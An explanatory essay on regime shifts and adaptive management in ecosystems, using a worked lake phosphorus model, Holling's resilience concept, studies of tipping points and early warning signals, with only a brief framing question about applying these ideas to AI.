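# Adaptive management of systems prone to regime shifts, and whether it can guide the handling of AI

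## What are regime shifts and adaptive management?

A regime shift is a large, abrupt and lasting change in how a system works. For example, a clear lake turns green with algae and stays green, or a fishery that gave a steady catch for decades collapses and does not recover when fishing stops. Adaptive management is a way of managing such systems without fully understanding them. The manager treats each policy as a test, watches what happens, and uses the result to correct the next policy. The ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed it with colleagues in the 1970s and 1980s, largely through work on fisheries, forests and land development.

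The ideas of regime shifts and adaptive management developed together, but they are somewhat in tension. Adaptive management relies on learning from errors, which requires errors that the manager can survive and reverse. A regime shift may be neither survivable nor reversible. With AI, a society might change slowly for years and then suddenly, so whether adaptive management could also guide the handling of AI depends a good deal on how serious this problem is.

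Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, define regime shifts as abrupt and persistent changes in structure and function. Their examples range from algae taking over coral reefs to the collapse of cooperation among people. How long a change must last to count as a regime shift is partly a matter of convention. They note that reef specialists require a change to last at least five years, while oceanographers expect decades.

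### One lake, worked through

Phosphorus reaches lakes from farms and sewage, and it feeds algae. The economists Bond and Loomis (2008), in *Using Numerical Dynamic Programming to Compare Passive and Active Learning*, studied a shallow lake that can be either clear and poor in nutrients or murky and rich in them. They took their model from Peterson, Carpenter and Brock, and added a critical concentration at which the lake's behaviour changes. Leaving out the random shocks that they also include, and putting the critical concentration at 0.7, the lake follows this rule from one period to the next:

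P(next) = 0.1P + 0.02 + l, when P is below 0.7

P(next) = 0.1P + 0.02 + l + 0.2, when P is 0.7 or more

P is the concentration of phosphorus, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the state of the system, which is what shifts. The loading that people add, l, is the driver, or outside pressure on the state. One-tenth of the phosphorus carries over from each period to the next, and 0.02 arrives naturally. The extra 0.2 is phosphorus that the lake itself recycles once the concentration is high enough, and this recycling helps keep the concentration high. Ecologists call such a loop a feedback. Some feedbacks damp a change and others, like this one, reinforce it.

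The lake settles where P(next) equals P. When P is below 0.7, this gives P = (0.02 + l) / 0.9, and when P is above 0.7, it gives P = (0.22 + l) / 0.9.

When the loading l is 0.50, the lake's concentration settles near 0.58. If the farms around the lake expand and loading rises to 0.62, the concentration reaches 0.698 after one period and 0.710 after two. Recycling starts once the concentration passes 0.7, so the third reading is 0.911. The concentration then rises slowly to about 0.93 and stays there. An increase in loading of about a quarter has raised the concentration by about 60 per cent, and more than half of that rise came in a single period.

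Putting loading back to 0.50 does not clear the lake, because recycling continues and the concentration settles at 0.80 instead of 0.58. Even a cut to 0.42 leaves it at 0.71, just inside the murky regime. The concentration drops under 0.7 and recycling stops only when loading falls below 0.41. If people cut loading to 0.40, the readings are 0.713, 0.691 and 0.489, and the lake becomes clear again, with a concentration close to 0.47.

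| Loading, l | Where a clear lake settles | Where a murky lake settles | Distance from the clear state to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.47 (it recovers) | 0.23 |
| 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 0.62 | 0.93 (it shifts) | 0.93 | no clear state |

The lake turns murky once loading passes 0.61 and turns clear again only below 0.41. This gap between the two thresholds is called hysteresis. Between them, the lake can be either clear or murky, depending on its history.

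Two thresholds are easy to confuse here. One is a level of the state, the concentration of 0.7 that separates the clear regime from the murky one. The other is a level of the driver, the loading of 0.61 above which the clear regime no longer exists. Rocha and colleagues point out that mathematicians call the first a "threshold" and the second a "tipping point", while most other writers use the terms interchangeably. The difference matters to managers because people can control loading but can only measure and influence concentration.

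The severity of the hysteresis depends on numbers that the manager may not have. In Bond and Loomis's model, the critical concentration is either 0.7 or 0.2, and the manager doesn't know which. If it is 0.2, a clear lake tips at a loading of only 0.16. Once it has tipped, recycling alone holds the concentration at 0.24 even if people stop all loading, so no cut in the driver brings the clear lake back. Two lakes that look alike from the shore could differ in this way, so that the same mistake is hard to reverse in one and permanent in the other.

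In real lakes, recycling increases gradually instead of switching on at a single point, and there is usually more than one driver. Rocha and colleagues suggest thinking of the threshold as a line or surface made up of all the combinations of drivers that would tip the system, blurred by random variation. They also stress that a regime need not be a resting point; a population that cycles, or even fluctuates chaotically within bounds, is in a regime too. The shocks that Bond and Loomis add are large. At a loading of 0.50, they would carry the clear lake across 0.7 in about one period in five, and the murky lake back across it in about one in four. With these shocks the lake flickers between regimes more than it shifts, so the version without them illustrates regime shifts better.

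A lake can leave its clear state in more than one way. If loading rises slowly past 0.61, the clear state disappears and the lake has to shift, which ecologists call a critical transition. If loading stays at 0.50 but a single storm washes in an extra 0.15, the concentration jumps to 0.73, recycling begins, and the lake ends at 0.80 even though loading is back to 0.50 by the next period. Some systems leave their regime because the driver changes too fast, although they would have stayed in it if the same change had been spread over a longer time. The lake equation cannot produce this kind of shift because its critical concentration stays at 0.7 however quickly loading rises.

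These routes call for different management. A limit on loading fully protects against the slowly rising driver, provided somebody knows where to set it. No loading between 0.41 and 0.61 is completely safe from a storm, though the margin of safety varies within that range.

### Resilience, and why steadiness can mislead

That margin is roughly what Holling meant by resilience. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) complained that ecologists had inherited from physics a habit of studying systems close to equilibrium, and had come to treat stability as the whole of a system's behaviour. He proposed separating stability from resilience. Stability is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable if it returns faster and fluctuates less. Resilience is a system's ability to absorb change and disturbance and still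 persist with the same relationships among its parts.

Holling described the second property in terms of a "domain of attraction", the set of conditions from which a system returns to the same regime. When the lake's loading is 0.50, concentrations below 0.7 belong to the clear domain and those of 0.7 or more belong to the murky one. Holling suggested two measures. The first is the size of the domain, which affects whether a chance disturbance will push the system out of it. The second is how far the underlying forces would have to change before the domain disappeared. The nearest counterparts in the lake are the 0.12 between the settled concentration and 0.7, and the 0.11 by which loading could still rise before the clear state disappeared.

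The lake also shows that resilience can fall while stability stays the same. At any loading, a small disturbance shrinks to a tenth of its size with each period, so by Holling's definition the lake is as stable at a loading of 0.60 as at 0.45. Yet its resilience, measured as distance to 0.7, is only 0.01 at the higher loading, down from 0.18 at the lower. Many systems return more and more slowly as a critical transition approaches, a symptom known as critical slowing down, but the equation for this lake is too simple to produce it. Later usage is looser, and Rocha and colleagues list the rate of return among the current measures of resilience, although Holling treated it as part of stability. Holling's sense of resilience is the useful one for asking how near a shift may be.

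The distinction led Holling to question how the foresters, fishery managers and water engineers of his day worked. They aimed for constancy, such as the largest catch that a stock could supply year after year, or a steady flow of water. He thought that this effort might shrink the system's domain of attraction while yields still looked healthy. A rare event that the system would once have absorbed could then make it collapse.

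His best illustration is the lake trout of Lake Michigan. From 1898 to 1940 the catch fluctuated around six million pounds a year. It then rose noticeably for four years before collapsing, and by the 1950s the trout had almost gone because natural reproduction had failed completely. The sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built, seems to have set off the collapse, even though there were still very few lampreys at the time. Drawing on earlier fisheries work, Holling explained that the harvest was probably already at the most the stock could bear, so even a small increase in deaths was too much. Heavy fishing also leaves a population younger, which brings it closer to the point where slight losses start a collapse. None of this was obvious from the decades of good catches.

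Holling went further and wrote that if the lamprey had not caused the trout to collapse, something else would have. Nobody can check that claim. Several pressures were acting on the Great Lakes at once, and Holling called his sample of cases biased, with few of them well documented over a long period. The trout are good evidence that a yield can stay steady while the safety margin shrinks, but much weaker evidence that pursuing a steady yield generally causes the margin to shrink. Holling wrote only that such a policy "might" have this effect.

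Holling was just as interested in systems that fluctuate widely but persist. The spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada, is rare for decades and then breaks out and kills most of the mature balsam fir. When he wrote, six outbreaks had occurred since the early 1700s. By the ordinary standard this forest is very unstable, but the outbreaks allow spruce and birch to persist, because the fir tends to crowd them out between outbreaks. Without the outbreaks, the mixture of species would probably disappear. Holling added a statistical analysis of thirty years of Canadian survey data on forest insects. Populations in harsh, variable climates swung widely and survived extremes, while those in mild climates kept steadier numbers and coped less well with extremes. His evolutionary explanation was that a varied environment, unlike a uniform one, preserves both types that can endure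 bad years and types that can exploit good ones.

By the end of the decade he and his co-workers had extended the argument to people. *Adaptive Environmental Management*, a short account by IIASA, the research institute in Austria where much of the work took place, quotes their warning that where surprise is reduced, both organisms and institutions "can 'forget' the existence of limits until it is too late". The idea is that managers who never meet a limit stop looking for it, and lose the skills and budgets for doing so. This is plausible, but it is an analogy from insects and fish and needs separate evidence for people.

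Variation is not good in itself. Holling, Bazykin and colleagues (1978), in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, called stability "a two-edged sword". They conceded that a designer with complete knowledge of a system and of what people want from it should keep the unexpected to a minimum. Their case for allowing variation depended on that knowledge being far from complete.

### Policy as a test

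A system's record can look steady even as the system gets closer to a regime shift, so managers also need to find out how it would respond to conditions it has not yet experienced. Adaptive management began with this problem. In *Adaptive Management, a Personal History* (Holling and Sundstrom, 2015), Holling traces the approach directly to his 1973 paper. His group at the University of British Columbia studied one managed ecosystem after another, and Walters became what he calls a central partner. The word "adaptive" came to Holling on a flight over Managua, as he thought about how extended families there had helped one another recover from an earthquake when formal services could not.

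The 1978 book grew out of a 1974 workshop and a two-year project supported by the United Nations Environment Programme. It criticised environmental impact assessment as governments then practised it. Engineers and economists would design a dam or a pipeline, and ecologists would review the finished plan. Holling and colleagues objected that the ecologists came in after the important choices had been made and, not knowing which facts would matter, tended to measure everything while explaining very little. They wanted ecological, economic and social understanding to inform the design from the start, and the design to keep changing after construction.

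Walters (1975), in *Adaptive Control Problems in Renewable Resource Development*, casts the reader as a fishery manager in a rowing boat on a featureless ocean. One fishing boat is in sight, the first of a possible fleet, and the manager must decide how large that fleet should eventually be. Nobody has fished these waters before, so the manager can learn little except by letting boats go out and seeing what they catch. Walters (1986), in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, claimed more generally that people will come to understand such resources through the experience of managing them, as a continuing experiment, and not through basic research or ecological theory. On this view, managers learn mainly from the policies they try, so waiting for the science to be finished before acting would mean waiting indefinitely.

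The procedure starts with a model. Holling and Sundstrom describe workshops in which scientists who knew a particular system built a simulation of it with others, sometimes including the officials responsible for it. The first workshop, on the Gulf Islands off British Columbia, dealt with the sale of land for holiday homes. The group adapted Holling's predator-prey equations, treating speculators as predators and plots of land as prey. By Holling's own assessment, the model's predictions held up for two decades. The workshops' models were deliberately small. About five variables, working at different scales, were usually enough to reproduce the qualitatively different ways a system could behave.

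Next the participants list rival hypotheses about whatever they do not know and run the model under each. A question is worth testing only if the choice of hypothesis changes the outcome, and they drop the others. For the lake, the critical concentration makes a large difference. With loading at 0.30, an initially clear lake settles at 0.36 if the critical concentration is 0.7, and at 0.58 if it is 0.2.

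The next step is to choose a policy, and here adaptive management differs from ordinary caution. A policy tests the hypotheses only if they predict different results under it. A manager who keeps the lake at 0.15 will get the same readings whether the critical level is 0.2 or 0.7, so even perfect instruments won't show which is right. To find out, the manager has to let the concentration stay between the two levels for some time, and if the critical level is 0.2, the lake will have shifted by then. In the workshops, participants tried three or four extreme policies with contrasting aims, but did so in the simulation, before looking for a policy that balanced those aims and that somebody might adopt.

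After each decision, the manager monitors the lake and revises the probability of each hypothesis. Suppose the concentration is 0.50, loading is 0.30, and the manager thinks the critical level is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.7. If it is 0.2, recycling is already under way and the next reading should be about 0.57. If it is 0.7, the next reading should be about 0.37. Suppose the reading is 0.57. With random shocks as large as Bond and Loomis assume, this is not conclusive, since an unusually wet season could have produced the same figure. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, raises the chance of the lower threshold from 50 to 73 per cent. A second reading as close to its prediction would raise it to 88 per cent. The manager then uses the revised probability to choose the next loading. This process depends on continued monitoring, which Holling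 and Sundstrom remark is easy to start and difficult to sustain.

*Appraising Adaptive Management* (Lee, 1999) places adaptive management between laboratory experiment and trial and error. In a laboratory, researchers control the conditions and repeat the experiment until they trust the result. In trial and error, people notice what solved a particular problem and try it again on similar ones. Adaptive management uses explicit hypotheses, as laboratory research does, but it works in the field, where researchers rarely have a control or a chance to repeat the experiment. Lee notes that the learning may not produce prediction or control in time. A late answer may still be useful for a slowly declining forest but useless for a lake approaching 0.7.

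### Passive and active forms

Researchers distinguish two versions of adaptive management, and much of the later argument about thresholds depends on the difference. In passive adaptive management, the manager chooses whatever looks best given current beliefs, then updates those beliefs from whatever results appear. In active adaptive management, the manager chooses actions partly to learn from them.

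Bond and Loomis formalize this. Their manager gains from phosphorus loading, because farming around the lake is profitable, but loses from phosphorus in the water, by an amount that grows with the square of the concentration. The manager tries to maximize the expected total over all future periods, with later periods counting slightly less. A passive manager calculates the best loading as if the current odds on the two thresholds would never change, then updates the odds by Bayes' rule after the next reading and repeats the calculation. This manager learns, but doesn't consider the value of learning when choosing a loading. An active manager includes the updating in the calculation, so the value of each possible loading includes both its immediate return and the benefit of the better decisions its result would allow later.

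If both managers face the same lake with the same beliefs, any difference between the loadings they choose is due to the value of information. Bond and Loomis define experimentation as that difference, though others in the field use the word more loosely. Under their definition, a manager who changes policy every year and studies the results carefully is not experimenting unless some of the changes differ from what the manager would choose based on present beliefs alone. The definition doesn't settle whether such departures are wise in a lake that may be close to its threshold, and Bond and Loomis expected only small gains from them.

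Both forms assume that the manager can try again after a mistake. Holling and colleagues wrote that people have always dealt with the unknown by trial and error, but that this works only if, at a minimum, the experiment does not destroy the experimenter or change the environment irreversibly, and the experimenter is willing to start again. They thought these conditions were becoming harder to meet. An operator can test the parts of a nuclear plant until they break, but not the whole plant. Even where retreat is physically possible, the money and reputation already sunk in a project often prevent it. To make trial and error workable again, they proposed designing policies whose failures people could recover from, which Holling later called "safe to fail". The lake more or less meets this standard if its critical concentration is 0.7, since some years of low loading would reverse a mistake.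 It does not if the critical concentration is 0.2, and the manager doesn't know at the start which value is correct.

Scholars of public administration had discussed the same problem earlier. Charles Lindblom, in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), defended the way officials actually make policy, by small departures from what they already do. He argued that nobody can work out all the consequences of a large reform, whereas a small step needs only a limited comparison with the present, and the next step can correct it if it goes wrong. Yehezkel Dror replied in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964) that this is sound only where present policy is already broadly satisfactory and where there is a high degree of continuity in both the problems and the means of dealing with them. The lake illustrates his objection. If loading rises from 0.50 in steps of 0.04, the first two steps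 each raise the settled concentration by 0.04. The third raises it by 0.27, from 0.67 to 0.94, and reversing that step lowers it only to 0.89.

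## Do real ecosystems have tipping points?

The lake in the previous section has a tipping point because Bond and Loomis wrote a critical concentration into its equation. Ecologists still disagree about how many real lakes, reefs and grasslands have tipping points. The distinction matters because, as Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) explained, an ecosystem with two stable states, like that lake, may hardly respond to gradual warming or pollution until it shifts. If it has only one, each increase in pressure does some harm, and each reduction should eventually undo some.

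### What would prove a critical transition

*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) lists five criteria for a critical transition: an abrupt shift, a positive feedback behind it, a driver that rises gradually, two distinct states under the same conditions, and hysteresis. The two states, which ecologists call "alternative stable states", should appear in measurements as two clusters with little in between. Regime shifts with other causes also meet some of these criteria.

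| Cause of the shift | Abrupt | Positive feedback | Gradual driver | Two states | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical transition | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sudden jump in the driver | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Chance disturbance, driver unchanged | yes | yes | no | yes | not visible |
| Steep but continuous response | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

All four causes produce an abrupt change, so a sudden jump or drop in a time series meets the first criterion but doesn't show which cause produced it. For example, in a lake with no recycling, P(next) is always 0.1P + 0.02 + l. If a new sewer suddenly raises loading from 0.50 to 0.82, the concentration climbs from 0.58 to 0.90 in one period and settles at 0.93. The lake with recycling reached the same level after its shift, and graphs of the two would look much alike. But if people divert the sewer, the lake without recycling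 is back at 0.58 after two periods.

A longer record can also change the conclusion. In a long enough time series, the North Pacific's often-cited regime shifts look like part of a regular slow cycle (Schröder, Persson and De Roos, 2005, *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*).

A steep but continuous response is the hardest to distinguish from a critical transition, because it differs only in lacking hysteresis. Researchers can observe hysteresis only when the driver comes back down, and in many ecosystems it never has. O'Brien and colleagues think that observations can suggest a critical transition but that confirming one takes experiments or models. Scheffer and Carpenter had also thought that field observations could provide only hints.

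### Experiments

Schröder and colleagues searched the literature up to 2004 and found 35 experiments of a kind that could settle whether ecosystems have tipping points. Some researchers raised a driver and lowered it again, to see whether the system shifted at different levels on the way up and the way down. Others disturbed a system to see whether it recovered, or started similar systems from different initial conditions to see whether they stayed different. A few treated replicates identically, to see whether they would end up in different states by chance alone.

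A state counted as stable only if it lasted for at least one full turnover of its individuals, which the reviewers judged by the life span of the longest-lived species. Fourteen experiments were unsuitable as tests, mostly because they were too short.

| Experiments | Found two states | Found no second state | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver raised and lowered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recovery after disturbance | 3 | 5 | 7 |
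| Different starting points | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Identical replicates | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **All designs** | **13** | **8** | **14** |
| of which in the laboratory | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| of which in the field | 3 | 6 | 10 |

The only conclusive test that moved a driver in both directions used baker's yeast. Among the conclusive experiments, 10 of 12 in the laboratory found two states, compared with 3 of 9 in the field. If the setting made no difference, a gap this wide would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Schröder and colleagues could not say what caused the gap. Laboratories exclude weather and other variation that may keep a natural system from settling into either state, and they mostly use small organisms that breed fast. Field experiments are also harder to do well.

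One of the three positive field results came from arctic salt marshes, which did not recover from heavy grazing by geese. The feedback is probably that plants improve the soil they grow in, so bare ground stays bare. None of the six marine experiments found two states. Only two experiments had manipulated whole ecosystems, both of them shallow lakes. One found no second state, and the other was inconclusive. By 2005, no experiment on a whole lake had met the reviewers' standard of proof, even though lakes are the usual example of a tipping point.

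Negative results can also be mistaken, because two states can coexist only over part of the driver's range. In the model lake, that part is loadings between 0.41 and 0.61. An experimenter who disturbed the lake at a loading of 0.35 would see it recover and might wrongly conclude that it had no second state. Schröder and colleagues concluded that alternative stable states are one possibility among several and should not be taken as the rule. They found no pattern by habitat or type of organism that would predict which systems have them, so each system needs its own test.

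### Collections of cases

There are far more field cases than experiments. Walker and Meyers (2004), in *Thresholds in Ecological and Social–Ecological Systems*, described a public database of published examples. It has 24 standard entries for each example, including what shifted, what drove the shift, whether it was reversible, and whether researchers had demonstrated it or only proposed it. They included every kind of regime shift, with or without alternative stable states, because they wanted to learn how to tell them apart. The literature they drew on contained more conceptual models than data. The North Pacific was one of the cases with extensive measurements, with 31 physical and 69 biological records over 33 years. Schröder and colleagues interpreted this case as a slow cycle.

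Walker and Meyers noted that few of the studies had tested a prior hypothesis about a threshold. More often, somebody noticed a shift and reported it afterwards, which biases the collection. People have little reason to write a paper about a lake that takes in extra phosphorus for thirty years without shifting, so the database doesn't count systems that stayed as they were under pressure. The same applies to the later Regime Shifts Database. Such collections can show that regime shifts happen and suggest how, but they can't show how common they are. Some of the reported cases may also not be true regime shifts. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 135 regime shifts reported in fresh waters, very few of which met the reviewers' criteria for a true one.

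Rocha and colleagues agree that thresholds are hard to measure but argue that researchers have located some. In coastal waters, many fish die when dissolved oxygen falls below 2 millilitres per litre, and below 0.5 conditions become toxic to people as well. This limit on what animals can tolerate does not by itself show that the water has two stable states. Their rainfall figures come closer to showing such states for forest and savanna. Forest gives way to savanna at about 1,500 millimetres a year, while savanna gives way to forest at about 2,000. Hysteresis would produce this gap, but the figures come from observation, and places that are now forest may differ from savannas in more than their history.

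### Pooled field data

A sample that wasn't selected for regime shifts avoids the recording bias. In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge*, Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020) assembled one from published meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. It has 36 data sets with 4,601 measured effects, all from experiments and observations in the field. Each effect compares a disturbed site with an undisturbed one, for pressures such as warming, fertilizer, fishing or land-use change. Most of the original researchers had not been looking for thresholds.

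If thresholds were common, responses should vary more once the pressure is strong enough to tip some systems but not others, and they should fall into separate groups. In 23 of the 36 data sets, the response changed with the strength of the pressure. The spread of responses changed significantly in only 8, and only 3 of those fit the pattern expected from a threshold: mammals under changing land use, corals under warming, and soil microbe respiration under fertilizer. None of the 36 showed two groups. Responses usually grew gradually with pressure, with wide variation around the trend. Across all the data, some responses were more than fivefold even at the weakest pressures.

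Hillebrand and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data and found that noise easily hides a threshold. Their test for separate groups lost its power at moderate noise, so its failure to find any in 36 data sets is weaker evidence against thresholds than it seems. They argued that a threshold nobody can detect is of little use in policy, and that one swamped by natural variability hardly matters to the ecosystem.

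That argument works for fluctuations within a single lake but not for differences between lakes. Suppose a thousand lakes follow the equation from the previous section, with critical concentrations spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.7. As loading rises from 0.16 to 0.61, the concentration in every lake jumps by at least 0.22, but at different loadings. The average concentration climbs in a straight line from 0.20 to 0.92, so the average alone would show gradual change. Variation inside one lake can have a similar effect. As the water gets cloudier, the deepest plants lose their light first and those in the shallows last, so a lake with a sloping bed may lose its plants gradually even if each patch has a sharp threshold.

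Short records can also hide thresholds. The experiments that Hillebrand and colleagues pooled rarely lasted longer than some tens of generations of the organisms involved. Walker and Meyers describe rangelands where shrubs spread until too little grass is left to carry a fire. The feedback changes at once because fire no longer holds the shrubs back, but shrubs grow slowly, so the landscape may take years to show it. Hillebrand and colleagues object that if a longer record could always reveal a threshold, no evidence would ever count against one. Their objection is fair against the general claim that ecosystems have thresholds, but weaker against a claim about one rangeland with a known mechanism, where researchers can measure whether enough grass remains to carry a fire.

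Part of the disagreement is about what "tipping point" means. Harper, Carrier-Belleau and colleagues (2026), in *Gaps in tipping points research across freshwater, marine, and terrestrial ecosystems*, call tipping points "ubiquitous". Their definition covers any point or zone of rapid change that leads to a different state, whether or not the change is reversible. A steep but continuous response would qualify, so tipping points in this sense could be common even if critical transitions are rare.

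### Shallow lakes over several years

Davidson and colleagues looked for two states in shallow lakes, where ecologists most expected to find them. They collected 2,986 summer averages of nutrients and chlorophyll-a, a pigment that indicates how much algae the water holds, from 902 lakes in Denmark and the United States. Weather and fish numbers scatter a single year's data so widely that they could fit either one state or two. Averaging several years for each lake should remove much of this noise. If there are two states, clear and murky lakes with the same nutrient level should then separate into two bands, and a single straight line should fit no better than before. If there is only one state, the line should fit better. The researchers confirmed on simulated lakes that their tests could distinguish the two cases.

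Averaging over five years improved the fit, and the points did not separate into two groups. Among the 99 lakes with five-year averages, phosphorus alone accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in chlorophyll, against 70 per cent for single years from the same lakes. Across all 902 lakes, the single-year figure was 44 per cent, so the lakes with long records were more predictable to begin with and may not represent the rest. Only 27 lakes with five-year averages fell in the middle range of nutrients, where two states are most likely. In simulations, lakes with an occasional, unstable second state gave much the same results as lakes without one. The study is good evidence against the claim that shallow lakes generally have two states, but it can't rule out that a few do.

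Other evidence from lakes also suggests that tipping points are uncommon. Managers have cleared murky lakes by removing the fish that eat zooplankton, the small animals that graze on algae. If clear water were a second stable state, it should last, but Davidson and colleagues report that where nutrients stayed high, the lakes typically turned murky again within five to ten years. In a conference abstract, Davidson and Sayer report that sediments from three shallow lakes record decades of progressive change before the underwater plants disappeared, with no clear sign of a sudden shift. O'Brien and colleagues also found few critical transitions among nine lakes with long monitoring records.

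### What this means for a manager

If change is usually gradual, a limit set just below a supposed threshold is a poor policy, because it permits a good deal of damage before the limit is reached. In idw's press release *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), Hillebrand warned that people who wait for clear tipping points may overlook small changes that add up, and come to accept a degraded ecosystem as healthy. Predictions of collapse that don't come true can also make real concerns look exaggerated. Daniel Graeber, a co-author of the chlorophyll study, says in *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023) that adding predatory fish cannot stabilize a shallow lake in the long term, and that the only remedy is to keep reducing nutrients, though he limits the finding to temperate regions.

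Adaptive management and the small steps that Lindblom defended suit ecosystems that change gradually. The main difficulty is that the response can be delayed. Davidson and colleagues cite lakes where fish and plants took 10 to 15 years to respond to a change in nutrients, partly because sediments hold old phosphorus. A manager who reduces the nutrients entering a lake and checks after five years may see no recovery and blame hysteresis, when the lake is only responding slowly.

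If abrupt change is real but rare, experience with other systems can mislead. Suppose nine lakes have no recycling, a tenth has a critical concentration of 0.7, and the loading in each rises from 0.58 to 0.62. In the nine, the settled concentration rises from 0.67 to 0.71, and returns to 0.67 when people reverse the increase. In the tenth, the same increase tips the lake, and reversing it does not bring back the clear water. A manager who had worked on the nine would have sound evidence that such increases have small, reversible effects, but would be badly wrong about the tenth. Knowing that only one lake in ten tips does not help much to identify which one. The manager needs evidence from the lake itself, such as how much phosphorus its sediment releases, before the loading goes up.

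## Can an approaching shift be detected?

A manager who cannot say in advance whether a lake will tip might still see the shift coming in measurements of the lake. Researchers have mostly looked for critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as a critical transition approaches. If this method works, the manager doesn't need to know where the threshold is or exactly what is pushing the system towards it. Slowing down follows from fairly simple mathematics, but only for some kinds of shift, and noisy data can hide or imitate it.

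### Why recovery slows

One of the simplest equations with a critical transition is

dx/dt = m − x²

Here x is the state of the system and dx/dt is how fast it changes. The driver is m, and conditions get worse as m falls. The state stops changing when x² equals m, so when m is positive the system has two resting points, √m and −√m. The state returns to √m after a small push in either direction, so √m is stable. A state below −√m keeps falling, so −√m is the threshold. As m falls, the two points move closer together, and they meet when m reaches zero. Once m is negative, no resting point remains and the system leaves its regime. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation.

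To see how quickly the system recovers, let y be a small distance from the stable state, so that x = √m + y. Substituting this into the equation gives

dy/dt = −2√m·y − y²

When y is small, y² is negligible, so the disturbance fades at a rate of 2√m. This recovery rate falls towards zero as m does.

Weather and other chance events constantly disturb the system, so researchers can see this without disturbing it on purpose. If these shocks are small, with strength s, the variance of x around its stable state is about s²/(4√m). Variance rises as m falls because the effects of old shocks last longer and add to those of new ones. Successive readings also become more alike. The correlation between readings one time unit apart, called lag-1 autocorrelation, is e^(−2√m), the share of a disturbance that remains after that time.

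| m | Stable state | Recovery rate | Time for a disturbance to shrink to a tenth | Variance, compared with m = 1 | Correlation one time unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.5 | 10 | 0.82 |

As m falls from 1 to 0.01, recovery becomes ten times slower and variance ten times larger. Most of this change happens as m nears zero. When m has fallen to 0.5, variance has risen by only about 40 per cent, which would be hard to notice in a short record.

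The formulas also assume that shocks are small compared with the distance to the threshold, which becomes less accurate as the threshold approaches. If s is 0.05 and m is 0.01, the threshold is about two and a half standard deviations from the stable state. An ordinary run of unfavorable shocks could then tip the system while m is still positive.

### Why some systems give no signal

The lake in the first section has a threshold at 0.7, but disturbances shrink to a tenth of their size each period at any loading. The correlation between successive readings therefore stays at 0.1, and the variance doesn't change either as long as the shocks are too small to carry the lake across the threshold. A manager could measure this lake perfectly and see no warning until the period in which it tips.

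This is because recycling in that lake switches on all at once. Suppose instead that it grows gradually, and that near the settled state each extra unit of phosphorus in the water releases r more units from the sediment. A disturbance then shrinks to 0.1 + r of its size each period. As loading rises, r rises too, and recovery slows. When r reaches 0.9, disturbances stop shrinking and the clear state disappears. So whether recovery slows before a shift depends on how recycling increases with phosphorus, which the manager may not know.

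Other shifts give no such warning because the system never gets near the point where its stable state disappears. A large storm can push a lake out of its clear state even while the lake still recovers quickly from small disturbances. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Anticipating critical transitions*, concluded that slowing down does not precede every sudden shift and can have other causes. A drop in temperature, for example, can slow recovery in a system that is far from a threshold. They recommended treating slowing down as a broad sign that the current regime may be changing, which calls for further diagnosis.

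Variance and autocorrelation can even fall before a transition. In *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) describe models in which this happens because recovery speeds up. Recovery can speed up when a change in the driver narrows the domain of attraction instead of weakening the pull back to the stable state. They also note that recovery slows before some changes that are not catastrophic. A manager therefore can't conclude from rising variance that a sudden shift is coming, or from flat variance that the system is safe.

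Where shocks are large, Scheffer and colleagues suggest looking for flickering, in which the system jumps back and forth between regimes before settling in the new one. Bond and Loomis's lake flickers when the shocks are large. Unlike slowing down, flickering shows that a second regime exists and roughly what it is like. But by the time flickering appears, the system has already crossed the threshold at least once.

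### The whole-lake experiment

The best field evidence for early warning signals comes from *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011). The researchers deliberately pushed a lake from one regime to another and watched for signals on the way. According to Seekell (2023), who wrote his dissertation on the experiment, they changed the fish in one of two small, adjacent lakes in the Upper Peninsula of Michigan and left the other alone as a reference.

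The experimental lake began with many small fish, which eat zooplankton, and only 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish. The team added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more in June and July 2009. The bass then bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,300 young bass. The small fish gathered in shoals, a common response to predators, and their numbers fell. By mid-August 2010 the lake had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and algae to the reference lake, which had had many bass throughout.

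The researchers sampled both lakes daily for three summers, and floating sensors measured chlorophyll every five minutes. For each day they calculated variance, recovery rate and other statistics from the previous 28 daily chlorophyll readings. In the experimental lake, variance was high for most of summer 2009 and early in the 2010 season. The recovery rate was close to zero for most of July 2009, and again in 2010 until late July. Slow fluctuations also became stronger relative to fast ones, as theory predicts. The clearest signals appeared about 13 months before the food web had finished changing.

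However, the shift had already begun when this 13-month period started. By July 2009 the team had added most of the bass, and the food web was reorganizing. Carpenter and colleagues expected cycles of zooplankton and algae during this reorganization, and such cycles raise variance by themselves. They write that the warnings could be detected during the transition, and that they did not test whether anyone could still have reversed it.

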